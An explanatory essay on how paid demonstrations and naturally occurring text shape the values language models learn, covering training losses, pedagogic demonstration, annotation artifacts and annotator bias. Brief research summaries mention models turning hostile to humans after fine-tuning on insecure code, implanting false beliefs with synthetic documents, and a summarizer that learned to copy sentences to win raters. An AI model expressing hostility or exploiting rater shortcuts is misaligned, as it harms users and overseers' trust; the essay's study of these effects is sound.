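# Paid demonstrations and naturally occurring text as sources of the values language models learn

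## Two kinds of human text and how models are trained on them

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of documents that people wrote for one another, much of it from the web. They then train it on much smaller sets of example conversations and judgments, which they have often hired people to produce. Writing a sample answer for a client is a different task from answering a stranger on a forum, even when the question is the same. Models learn opinions and manners from text along with facts, so the change of source could affect the picture of human values and reasoning that a model ends up with.

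Suppose a man asks whether he should tell a close friend that her plan to open a café is bad. One forum user might reply, "Tell her before she signs the lease. I kept quiet when my brother did the same thing, and he lost the house." Another might answer underneath, "Nobody asked for your opinion." Now suppose the question goes to a contractor, someone a company pays to write or check training text, who must follow the guidelines published in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) for a project to build an open chatbot. Those guidelines require a polite, concise reply that, when the user wants an opinion, gives at least two common viewpoints without presenting any as the assistant's own. Even a contractor who privately thinks the friend should hear it tonight will write that some people value honesty between friends while others prefer to offer support, and will probably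 suggest a gentle way to raise the subject.

The forum replies are organic text, which people write for their own readers and purposes, not to train a model. Organic text is not necessarily sincere, since people boast, troll and advertise on forums. The contractor's reply is a commissioned demonstration, which is a reply or explanation written to a client's instructions, usually for pay, for a model to imitate. An answer that a language model produces is machine-written text, even when a contractor submits it as their own, as some do.

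### From base model to assistant

The first stage of training yields a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a large corpus. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In an example from the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model asked to name the French capital might respond with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if writing a quiz, whereas a model trained on instructions would answer Paris. Given the café question, a base model might produce the blunt reply, the rude one, or a moderator's warning. Organic text enters in bulk at this stage and brings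 the disagreements of the people who wrote it.

Post-training is everything that comes after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. Take a prompt x and an example reply y that consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the example reply:

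loss = −log p(y | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

A token in the example adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. Training reduces the loss, so where the contractor wrote "some people feel" and the model would have continued with "tell her", it makes "some people feel" more likely, whether or not the contractor believed the sentence.

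SFT uses the same loss as base model training, but developers usually mask the prompt, as the RLHF Book explains, so the model receives the user's question as context but isn't trained to predict it. Prompt writers therefore decide which topics come up, while reply writers supply the words the model learns to produce. SFT can require little data and computation. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations, and fine-tuning their largest model on these took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3, their base model.

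Preference tuning makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. For InstructGPT, contractors saw between four and nine replies to the same prompt and ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a numerical score r, on every pair of replies within a ranking. Where a rater preferred reply A to reply B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

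The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as A's score rises above B's. In the last step, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the language model to produce replies with high scores, and penalized it for drifting far from the SFT model. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected replies relative to those of a reference copy of the model.

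In preference tuning, people contribute mostly judgments rather than text, because the replies they compare usually come from a model. A rater, paid or unpaid, can only choose among the replies on the screen. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen reply is often only better than the alternatives, not correct in any absolute sense. If both replies to the café question weigh two viewpoints, neither choice gives the model an example of bluntness.

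Developers now rely less on human demonstrations than InstructGPT's makers did in 2022. According to the RLHF Book, datasets of about 10,000 human-written examples were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but large machine-written datasets now work best on most tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same shift away from datasets in which people wrote the instructions for every task. The order of the training stages has changed less. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, SFT still comes first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The datasets have grown, however. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's datasets contain 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

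Companies still buy human writing. Lambert reports that, apart from preference data, buyers now mainly want prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some also want complete demonstrations. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project at the data company Mercor. Several hundred contractors wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal.

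### What changes when a client commissions the text

The forum reply and the contractor's reply differ in who writes them, which reader the writer has in mind, how the writer is rewarded, and what someone filters out afterwards. These four factors nearly always change together.

People answer forum questions that catch their eye, often because something similar happened to them, whereas contractors take whichever task comes next. The group of contractors can also be very small. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who now do such work.

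The man with the worrying friend will read the forum reply, as will bystanders who may object to it, but a contractor has no such person to write to. One of the Mercor contractors, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, never learned whose model she was writing for or what the project was for; her managers spoke only of "the client". A writer may also have to write as a character. In Hugging Face's *No Robots*, a public set of 10,000 human-written instructions and demonstrations, one prompt describes a timid chatbot named Bunny that stutters. When a user asks when the Library of Alexandria burned down, the reply begins "Umm, I-I think that was in 48 BC". The hesitation is part of the character, so it isn't evidence that the writer was unsure of the date.

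Forum users get thanks, standing or the pleasure of being right, while contractors are paid for as long as the client accepts their work and the project lasts. Katya, for example, first came to Mercor through an advertisement offering $45 an hour and up, and her project stopped two days after she started.

Voters and moderators filter forum text by pushing replies down or deleting them, and the developers who assemble a training corpus discard more. The client filters commissioned text by the same standard that the writer worked under. Reviewers later checked what Katya's team wrote. Such reviewers could easily reject a blunt reply that forum readers loved. Lambert notes that teams who buy preference data expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what they want.

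Suppose a model trained on forum replies turns out blunter than one trained on contractors' replies. Payment might explain the difference, but so might the instructions, the lack of a real person with a problem, the choice of writers, or the reviewers' deletions. To isolate payment, a researcher would have to give similar people the same questions and instructions, pay only half of them, and keep everything they wrote. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the preferences behind InstructGPT depended on the instructions, the setting of a paid job, and who gave the instructions. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2023) similarly worried in *When Crowd Meets Persona* that paid conversations may differ from the way crowd workers behave in real settings, but privacy makes real conversations hard to collect.

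### Hard cases

Payment is a poor test of whether a text is a demonstration or organic text. A newspaper pays its columnist, and an editor trims the column and applies a style guide. The column is still organic text because the columnist wrote it for the paper's readers, and it remains so even if the paper later sells its archive to an AI company.

Some forums reward their users without paying them. On the company version of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, an author gains 10 points when someone votes an answer up, gains 15 when the asker accepts it, and loses 2 when someone votes it down, according to the help page *What is reputation?* Users with enough points get privileges close to a moderator's. The points very likely affect what people write, but the answers still count as organic text because the points come from readers judging an answer for their own use.

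OpenAssistant had a similar system. Kilcher and colleagues gave their volunteers points, ranked them on leaderboards, and took points away for replies that others marked as spam or voted down. More than 13,500 people took part without a wage. Some played the part of an assistant so that a model could imitate them, and they followed the same guidelines as the imaginary contractor with the café question. Apart from the lack of pay, their replies are commissioned demonstrations. Volunteers who played the user had to ask questions that reflected real-life needs and contained no typos. The researchers observed that models trained on the data kept closely to the guidelines. That fits the idea that the specification shapes the model whether or not the writers are paid, although a proper test would need a second group of volunteers who wrote without guidelines.

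Commissioned demonstrations therefore differ from organic text because they are written to a specification for a model, not simply because they are paid for. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a client's specification can run to many pages or amount to little more than "be helpful".

Chats between real users and a chatbot contain both human and machine-written text, so calling them "human data" is ambiguous unless it is clear which part is meant. *WildChat* (2024) presents one million conversations with ChatGPT, collected from people who received free access in return for their consent. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), they had to consent twice but needed no account, and they are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users. Some may have come from countries that ban ChatGPT, and some may have wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. The users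 wrote for their own purposes, so their prompts are organic text, even if free access is compensation of sorts. The replies are machine-written. Since developers usually mask the prompt in SFT, a model fine-tuned on these conversations learns to reproduce ChatGPT's replies, not the users' prompts.

*FineInstructions* (2026) mixes the sources even within a single reply. It matches about 18 million templates, based on real users' queries, to documents that people wrote, then turns the documents into billions of questions and answers. A model writes these pairs, but much of their substance comes from organic text.

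### What "a model's values" means

"A model's values" means the positions its replies take on questions that facts do not settle. Whether the café's rent will exceed its takings is a question of fact, but the man could know everything about the rent and still not know whether he should tell his friend. This usage follows *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts a question that calls for a value judgment, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with one that does not, "What is the current immigration rate?" *Value Drifts* sorts replies to value questions into support, neutral and oppose, and measures how often a model takes each position.

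Neutrality counts as a position in this scheme. A model that always answers the café question with two viewpoints and no advice has taken the position that OpenAssistant's guidelines prescribed. The definition does not require the model to believe or want anything.

A count of positions also leaves out reasons, which matters for any claim about human reasoning. One reply might advise the man to speak up because friends owe each other honesty, and another because she will blame him later if he stays silent. The count would not distinguish these replies, but a model trained only on advice about avoiding blame would learn something different about friendship than one trained on advice about honesty.

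## What a demonstration reveals when its writer knows it will be used to teach

A cook making dinner alone washes their hands quickly after handling raw chicken. If a beginner is watching, the same cook may wash slowly and in full view, so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish doing a task from showing someone how to do it. An observer can learn from both but has to interpret them differently, because the cook doesn't wash that slowly when alone.

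A forum user who tells the man with the worrying friend about a brother who lost his house is giving him advice, while a contractor who answers the same question knows that the answer will show a model how to give advice.

### Two models of the demonstrator

The formal work on this difference comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it. The goal takes the form of a reward function r, a rule that gives every course of action a score. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two models of the person whose behaviour the program observes. The literal demonstrator simply acts well under r:

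P_lit(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))

Here d is a demonstration, such as a path across a park, r(d) is its score, and P_lit(d | r) is the probability that a person with goal r takes it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, we compute exp(r(d)) for every possible path and divide each result by the total, so that they add up to one. A path that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, so the person favours good paths without always taking the best.

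A literal learner assumes that it is observing such a person and reasons backwards by Bayes' rule. If it starts with equal probabilities for all goals, its probability for goal r after seeing d is

L_lit(r | d) ∝ P_lit(d | r)

The pedagogic demonstrator anticipates this learner and favours whatever will lead it to the right goal:

P_ped(d | r) ∝ L_lit(r | d)

Ho and colleagues give the example of someone teaching "even numbers" by example. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, but a beginner who sees the first will probably conclude that the concept is the number 2, so a good teacher picks the second. A pedagogic learner assumes that the demonstrator chose the demonstration to teach, so L_ped(r | d) ∝ P_ped(d | r), where d is the demonstration and r is what it is meant to teach.

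Milli and Dragan's own illustration is a woman crossing a park, where pavement is always acceptable and the learner must find out whether grass is too. If it is, a literal walker is equally likely to take either. If it isn't, suppose she always keeps to the pavement. A literal learner that sees her on the pavement lowers its probability that grass is acceptable from 1/2 to 1/3. Walking on the grass would show that it is acceptable, so under the formula a pedagogic walker takes the grass three times in four when she can. A pedagogic learner expects this, so seeing her on the pavement lowers its probability to 1/5. If she was actually a literal walker who happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic learner has inferred too much from her choice. A literal learner watching a pedagogic walker infers too little.

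Milli and Dragan proved that concluding too little is the safer mistake, whatever the task. Write U(demonstrator, learner) for the payoff the two share, for instance how often the learner identifies the goal. Then

U(ped, ped) ≥ U(ped, lit) ≥ U(lit, lit) ≥ U(lit, ped)

The first and last inequalities hold because each learner is the best possible one for the demonstrator it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic demonstrator, by definition, does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal demonstrator would.

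### The experiment with real people

To test the ranking, Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker moved across a grid towards a goal tile worth 10 points. White tiles were safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. The experimenters told every worker which colours were safe. Half the workers earned a bonus only for their own points. The other half knew that another person would study their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would also count towards the workers' bonuses.

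Workers in the first group took efficient routes. Those in the second took detours to step on several safe colours and looped back over them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. Both groups were paid, so payment alone can't explain the looping. The second group also had someone to teach and a bonus that depended on teaching well. Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard algorithm that assumes demonstrators are only doing the task. It recovered the reward function better from the second group's paths. A demonstrator who has the learner in mind therefore helps the learner infer the goal.

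Milli and Dragan gave both of their learners the same paths and counted how often each learner's best guess was the true reward function. In their model of the pedagogic demonstrator, each step earned its ordinary points plus a bonus for raising the probability the learner assigned to that function.

| People were | Learner assumed | Rank in theory | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Showing (pedagogic) | 1 | 2 |
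| Showing | Doing (literal) | 2 | 1 |
| Doing | Doing (literal) | 3 | 3 |
| Doing | Showing (pedagogic) | 4 | 4 |

As the proof implies, the pedagogic learner with literal people did significantly worse than the literal learner with pedagogic people. Surprisingly, the literal learner did best when people were trying to teach, slightly better than the pedagogic learner, although that difference was not significant.

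Part of the reason is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the workers who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. This variation can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must also depart from the pedagogic model in ways that nobody had modelled. Ho and colleagues had seen one such departure in an earlier experiment, where people showing the way to a corner tile swerved towards it more often than the model predicted.

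A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily fix this. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner a model that predicted the workers' steps more accurately, it did not infer the reward function any better. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can produce a large error in the inferred goal. But its experimental results were more encouraging, with the inferred goals steadily improving as the model came closer to real behaviour.

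### Three tactful replies

Contractors differ from the ideal teacher in a more basic way, because they demonstrate someone else's goal. The workers in the grid experiment did too. The experimenters decided which colours were safe, so a path that looped over purple tiles was good evidence of their decision but no evidence that the worker liked purple.

In a constructed example, a learner starts with even odds on whether the people in some population prize tact or candour. An organic reply to the café question is tactful with probability 0.6 if they prize tact and 0.2 if they prize candour. Each tactful reply therefore multiplies the odds in favour of tact by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Three independent tactful replies multiply them by 27, which raises the probability that people prize tact to about 96%.

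Now suppose that the three replies come from contractors whose guidelines require tact, and that contractors comply 95% of the time whatever their private values. Each reply then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds stay even no matter how many replies there are.

The replies are evidence of what the client wants. If a client who wants tact would receive a tactful reply 95% of the time, and a client who wants candour only 5% of the time, each tactful reply multiplies the odds that this client wants tact by 19, and three multiply them by 6,859. A learner that mistook these commissioned replies for organic ones would attribute the client's wish to the writers. It would arrive at odds of 27 to 1 that the writers themselves prefer tact, with no evidence for it, and more data would make it more confident. This error is worse than the literal learner's on the grid, because there the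 path was evidence about the goal the learner was looking for.

Real guidelines usually leave writers some choice. Suppose contractors who prize tact write tactfully 95% of the time, and those who prize candour do so 90% of the time. It then takes 61 tactful replies to reach the odds of 27 to 1 that three forum replies gave. A blunt reply is more informative because it doubles the odds in favour of candour. But reviewers working from the same guidelines will reject blunt replies, and once they have removed them all, the remaining tactful replies carry no information about what their writers prize.

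The example overstates the evidence from naturally occurring text. Forum users read one another's posts before replying, so three replies in a thread are not independent and justify odds of less than 27 to 1. The example also assumes that every writer values one thing or the other, but some have no opinion, and some contractors write whatever finishes the task fastest.

### Imitation and inference

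Supervised fine-tuning involves none of this reasoning, because the loss calculation doesn't account for why someone wrote the example reply. A model that fitted its examples perfectly would produce each kind of reply as often as it appears in them. Trained on the organic replies above, it would be tactful 60% of the time if the population valued tact and 20% if it valued candour. Trained on the commissioned replies, it would be tactful 95% of the time in either case.

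Imitation also copies behaviour that was meant to teach. A program trained to reproduce the paths of workers who were showing the task would loop over coloured tiles even with nobody there to learn from it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that such demonstrations depend on actor and observer both understanding that the actor means to convey something about the act. That understanding gives a pause or an exaggeration its meaning. A contractor might exaggerate courtesy to make sure the point gets across, and SFT would make exaggerated courtesy more likely. This follows from the training loss, but the grid experiments, with eight possible goals and no language, can't show how large the effect is in a chatbot.

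### Whether models discount text by its source

A language model could still come to treat sources differently without any explicit inference, because knowing where a text comes from helps to predict it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a base model learned faster when each training document was preceded by its web address, and a suitable address at the start of a prompt could later steer the model's output. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion, whereas labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with such labels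 became worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text it was.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to showing that a model can discount a source as well as tell it apart from others. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements linking the aliases to the people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, the first marking statements that always agreed with the answers and the second marking statements that never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements without related questions, and it absorbed more from those with the first tag. The effect was small, appeared only in models of about a billion parameters or more, and grew with size. On one test,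 the model absorbed more from statements with an unfamiliar third tag than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

In that experiment, a source was reliable if its statements helped to predict other training text. A contractor's tactful reply would easily meet that standard, since thousands of other replies written to the same guidelines agree with it. Nothing in the data would show that the reply is poor evidence of what the contractor values.

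*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing commissioned behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written entirely in capitals. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, which put less pressure on the model to change in general. The method also worked on behaviour closer to values. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, and a training instruction that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this. Instructions that didn't mention the bad behaviour, such as one about writing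 code for users, had no such effect.

So a model can discount behaviour that someone asked for, if the request is in the training text. In ordinary SFT, the example contains the user's question and the contractor's reply, but not the contractor's guidelines. A developer who wants a tactful assistant has little reason to include them. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a mathematical model in which traits learned under a special instruction may carry over only weakly once the instruction is removed, including traits the developer wants to keep.

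A warning given after training has much less effect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. Its answers barely changed for most claims, although absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, were easier to dislodge. These experiments concern facts, languages and sabotaged code, and none tested whether a model gives less weight to an opinion because a client paid for it.

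### Considered and spontaneous writing

The tact example supports organic text as the better evidence only if what people write unprompted reflects what they value. Forum users also write to impress, win arguments and get attention. Someone who reads the café thread and agrees with the gentlest reply but doesn't post leaves no text, so a corpus over-represents people who post, especially those who post a lot.

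Spontaneous behaviour can also go against a person's own standards. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, analyses an economic model in which people first decide which options to leave open and later choose among them under temptation. Someone on a diet might keep no cake in the house, yet eat it at a party. Milli shows that a learner that treats people as rational and ignores temptation can't recover the preferences they hold beforehand, but can if it asks them in advance to compare whole sets of options. Typing an insult in anger is like eating the cake at the party. Commissioned writing could be like the earlier decision, since a contractor with time to think can write down how they believe people should treat a friend.

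The usual objection to learning values from considered writing is that people flatter themselves when asked. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarizes a long tradition in economics which holds that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers, while choices reveal what people do when they face constraints and trade-offs. The objection applies to a model meant to predict how people will treat each other, because their ideals will mislead it. But a model meant to advise people in ways they would endorse needs to learn their ideals rather than their behaviour on a bad day.

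People may also be bad at putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of gambles and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. The model predicted 74% of a person's later choices from their earlier ones, and 71% from their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. The difficulty lay mostly in the writing, because instructions that an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the choices. The result modestly favours learning from behaviour over learning from stated preferences. But Ellis and Huang scored both methods by how well they predicted further choices, so the experiment could not have shown that the instructions captured an ideal that the choices fell short of. The choices also weren't spontaneous in the way a forum quarrel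 is.

Choices between chatbot replies are also imperfect evidence of people's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated models' replies and explained their ratings. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values. General qualities of the reply mattered far more. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly to the assumption, borrowed from economics, that preferences adequately represent values.

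The argument for considered writing supports commissioned text only where the client wants the writer's own judgment, which OpenAssistant's two-viewpoint rule excludes. A client could instead ask contractors to think about the café question for a day and write what they would really advise. If those who prize tact replied tactfully with probability 0.8, and those who prize candour did so with probability 0.1, a single tactful reply would favour, by 8 to 1, the hypothesis that its writer prizes tact, compared with 3 to 1 for a tactful reply from the forum.

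## How pay and instructions shape what crowd workers write

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk usually earn a fixed sum for each task, so someone who takes twice as long earns half as much per hour. Researchers have collected many language datasets there and on similar platforms. They often publish their instructions along with the results, so we can compare what they asked for with what the workers wrote.

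### Three captions for a photograph

The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They wanted to train programs to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers wrote the examples. A worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true (an entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (a contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as false.

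The workers did well by the standard that Bowman and colleagues checked. Four other workers labelled each pair in a sample of about 57,000, and the majority label matched the writer's 91% of the time. But a caption could pass this check even if its writer had already used it for other photographs. A few workers did reuse one sentence for many photographs, and the researchers warned against it in a list of frequently asked questions. The workers also kept their captions about as short as the job allowed, at 8.3 tokens on average compared with 14.1 for the originals.

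The label describes how two sentences relate, so one sentence on its own should reveal little about it. "There are animals outdoors" is true of dogs in a field and false of an empty kitchen. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the original captions, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It picked the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test sentences, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with the same design but more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, where always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

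An annotation artifact is a pattern like these, which comes from how workers did the task and not from the thing the researchers meant to study. To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The result is zero if the word is no more common under that label than elsewhere. If the word appears under the label two and a half times as often as expected by chance, the result is log 2.5, or about 0.92. The highest-scoring words suggest how the workers approached the task.

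| Caption had to be | Tell-tale words | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Possibly true | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a detail or motive that the original leaves open |
| Definitely false | nobody, no, never, sleeping, naked, cat | Deny the original, or name something that rules it out |

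"Sleeping" is an especially easy way to contradict a caption, because someone who is asleep isn't doing whatever the original caption describes. "Naked" contradicts any mention of clothes, and "cat" is useful because so many of the photographs show dogs. Sentence length was also a clue to the label. Half of the possibly true captions had nine tokens or more, while 60% of the definitely true ones had seven or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote a true caption just by deleting words from the original, since 8.8% of the true captions contained no new words, compared with 0.2% of the others.

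Gururangan and colleagues inferred these shortcuts from the text and did not watch or interview the workers. They also stressed that even the words that best predict a label are not very frequent, so workers must have used many different shortcuts. Some ways of being true or false turn up far too often across the captions, but this doesn't make any single caption wrong. It is accurate, for example, to call a dog an animal. Because the problem is one of frequency, it is hard to repair afterwards. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the caption is not a contradiction.

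Models trained on the corpus learned the shortcuts. The best of three specialized systems labelled 86.5% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. It scored 93.4% on the pairs that the classifier had got right without the original caption, but only 72.7% on the rest.

### Examples that come back in the data

Two of the words that mark a true SNLI caption, "animals" and "outdoors", appear in the example about the dogs. The possibly true, or neutral, caption in that example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", as did many of the neutral captions workers wrote. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the example had given workers these ideas.

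Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 other datasets, most of them collections of questions that crowd workers had written. For each dataset, they read the examples in the instructions, picked out the most common word pattern, and counted how often it recurred in what the workers wrote. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples shared the pattern, and so did 60.5% of the collected items. They call this instruction bias. In one part of a dataset about time, every example in the instructions used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although workers could also have written "What is the duration of". In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

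Parmar and colleagues think the subject itself is unlikely to explain the repetition, partly because two datasets that test the same skill, combining several facts to reach an answer, have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. For two of the datasets, they also compared what workers wrote with and without examples, and found the dominant pattern much rarer without them. That comparison is good evidence that the examples caused much of the repetition. It doesn't measure how far the questions differ from those people ask when they want to know something, because the researchers knew of no collection of equally complex natural questions to compare them with.

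The repetition also affected models. The researchers trained two sizes of the language model T5 only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions that did and questions that didn't. Over the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model averaged about 53 on questions with the pattern and 44 on those without it, while the larger one averaged 54 and 50. Training on all the questions narrowed the gaps. The larger model depended less on the pattern, and today's leading models are far larger, so the loss of accuracy may matter less now. But a model trained to write such questions rather than answer them would still learn to write mostly "how long" questions.

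### One worker's habits

Instructions push all workers in the same direction, but workers also have their own habits, which matter more when a few people write most of the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One of the 84 workers who wrote OpenBookQA produced 24% of it.

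The researchers first gave a model each writer's identification number along with the question. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, although knowing who wrote a science question should not help answer it. Accuracy also rose by about 1.6 points on both CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain could easily be chance. In a second experiment, a model learned to recognize the most productive OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA writers from their text alone, but it did poorly with MultiNLI's writers.

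Geva and colleagues then tested models on writers whose work was missing from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups of new writers, by as much as 23 points. To check whether those writers had just asked harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30 percent of that person's questions into the training data. For both sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse because it lacked examples from that writer, not because the questions were inherently hard. On MultiNLI the same step made almost no difference, perhaps because that dataset has 400,000 examples and no writer dominates it. Demonstrations from a small team of contractors who each write hundreds look more like OpenBookQA than MultiNLI in this respect.

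### The same instructions without the wage

Low pay and hurry probably don't explain all of this. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, which are not paid and gain nothing by finishing early. The models wrote new captions for about a third of the photographs in the training set. Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers to predict the label from the new captions alone. These classifiers were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human captions.

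The models' shortcuts resembled the workers'. GPT-4's true captions often contained "person" and "outdoors", and its roughly 45,000 false captions used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Many tell-tale words, such as "couch" for Mistral and "catch" for Llama, came directly from the example about the dogs. A classifier trained on the human captions labelled GPT-4's captions more accurately (88%) than human ones (72%).

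So the task and its instructions can produce artifacts even when no one is paid. The experiment doesn't show how much of the pattern in the workers' writing has the same cause, because language models learn from human text and might have absorbed the workers' habits from SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak found little overlap in wording between the models' captions and the human ones, which rules out simple copying but not a subtler influence. They had hoped to check this with models whose training data is public, but those models couldn't write accurate captions. Pay may still have affected the workers. The result does suggest that replacing hurried workers with a model makes the text more uniform.

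### The summarizer that learned to copy

Raters, like writers, take shortcuts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project on preference tuning, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Raters hired through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time, and the main models learned from 60,000 such choices. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying.

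The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. It copied selectively, skipping opening lines such as "hi" or "hello". Copying also kept it accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. For a model they had trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names.

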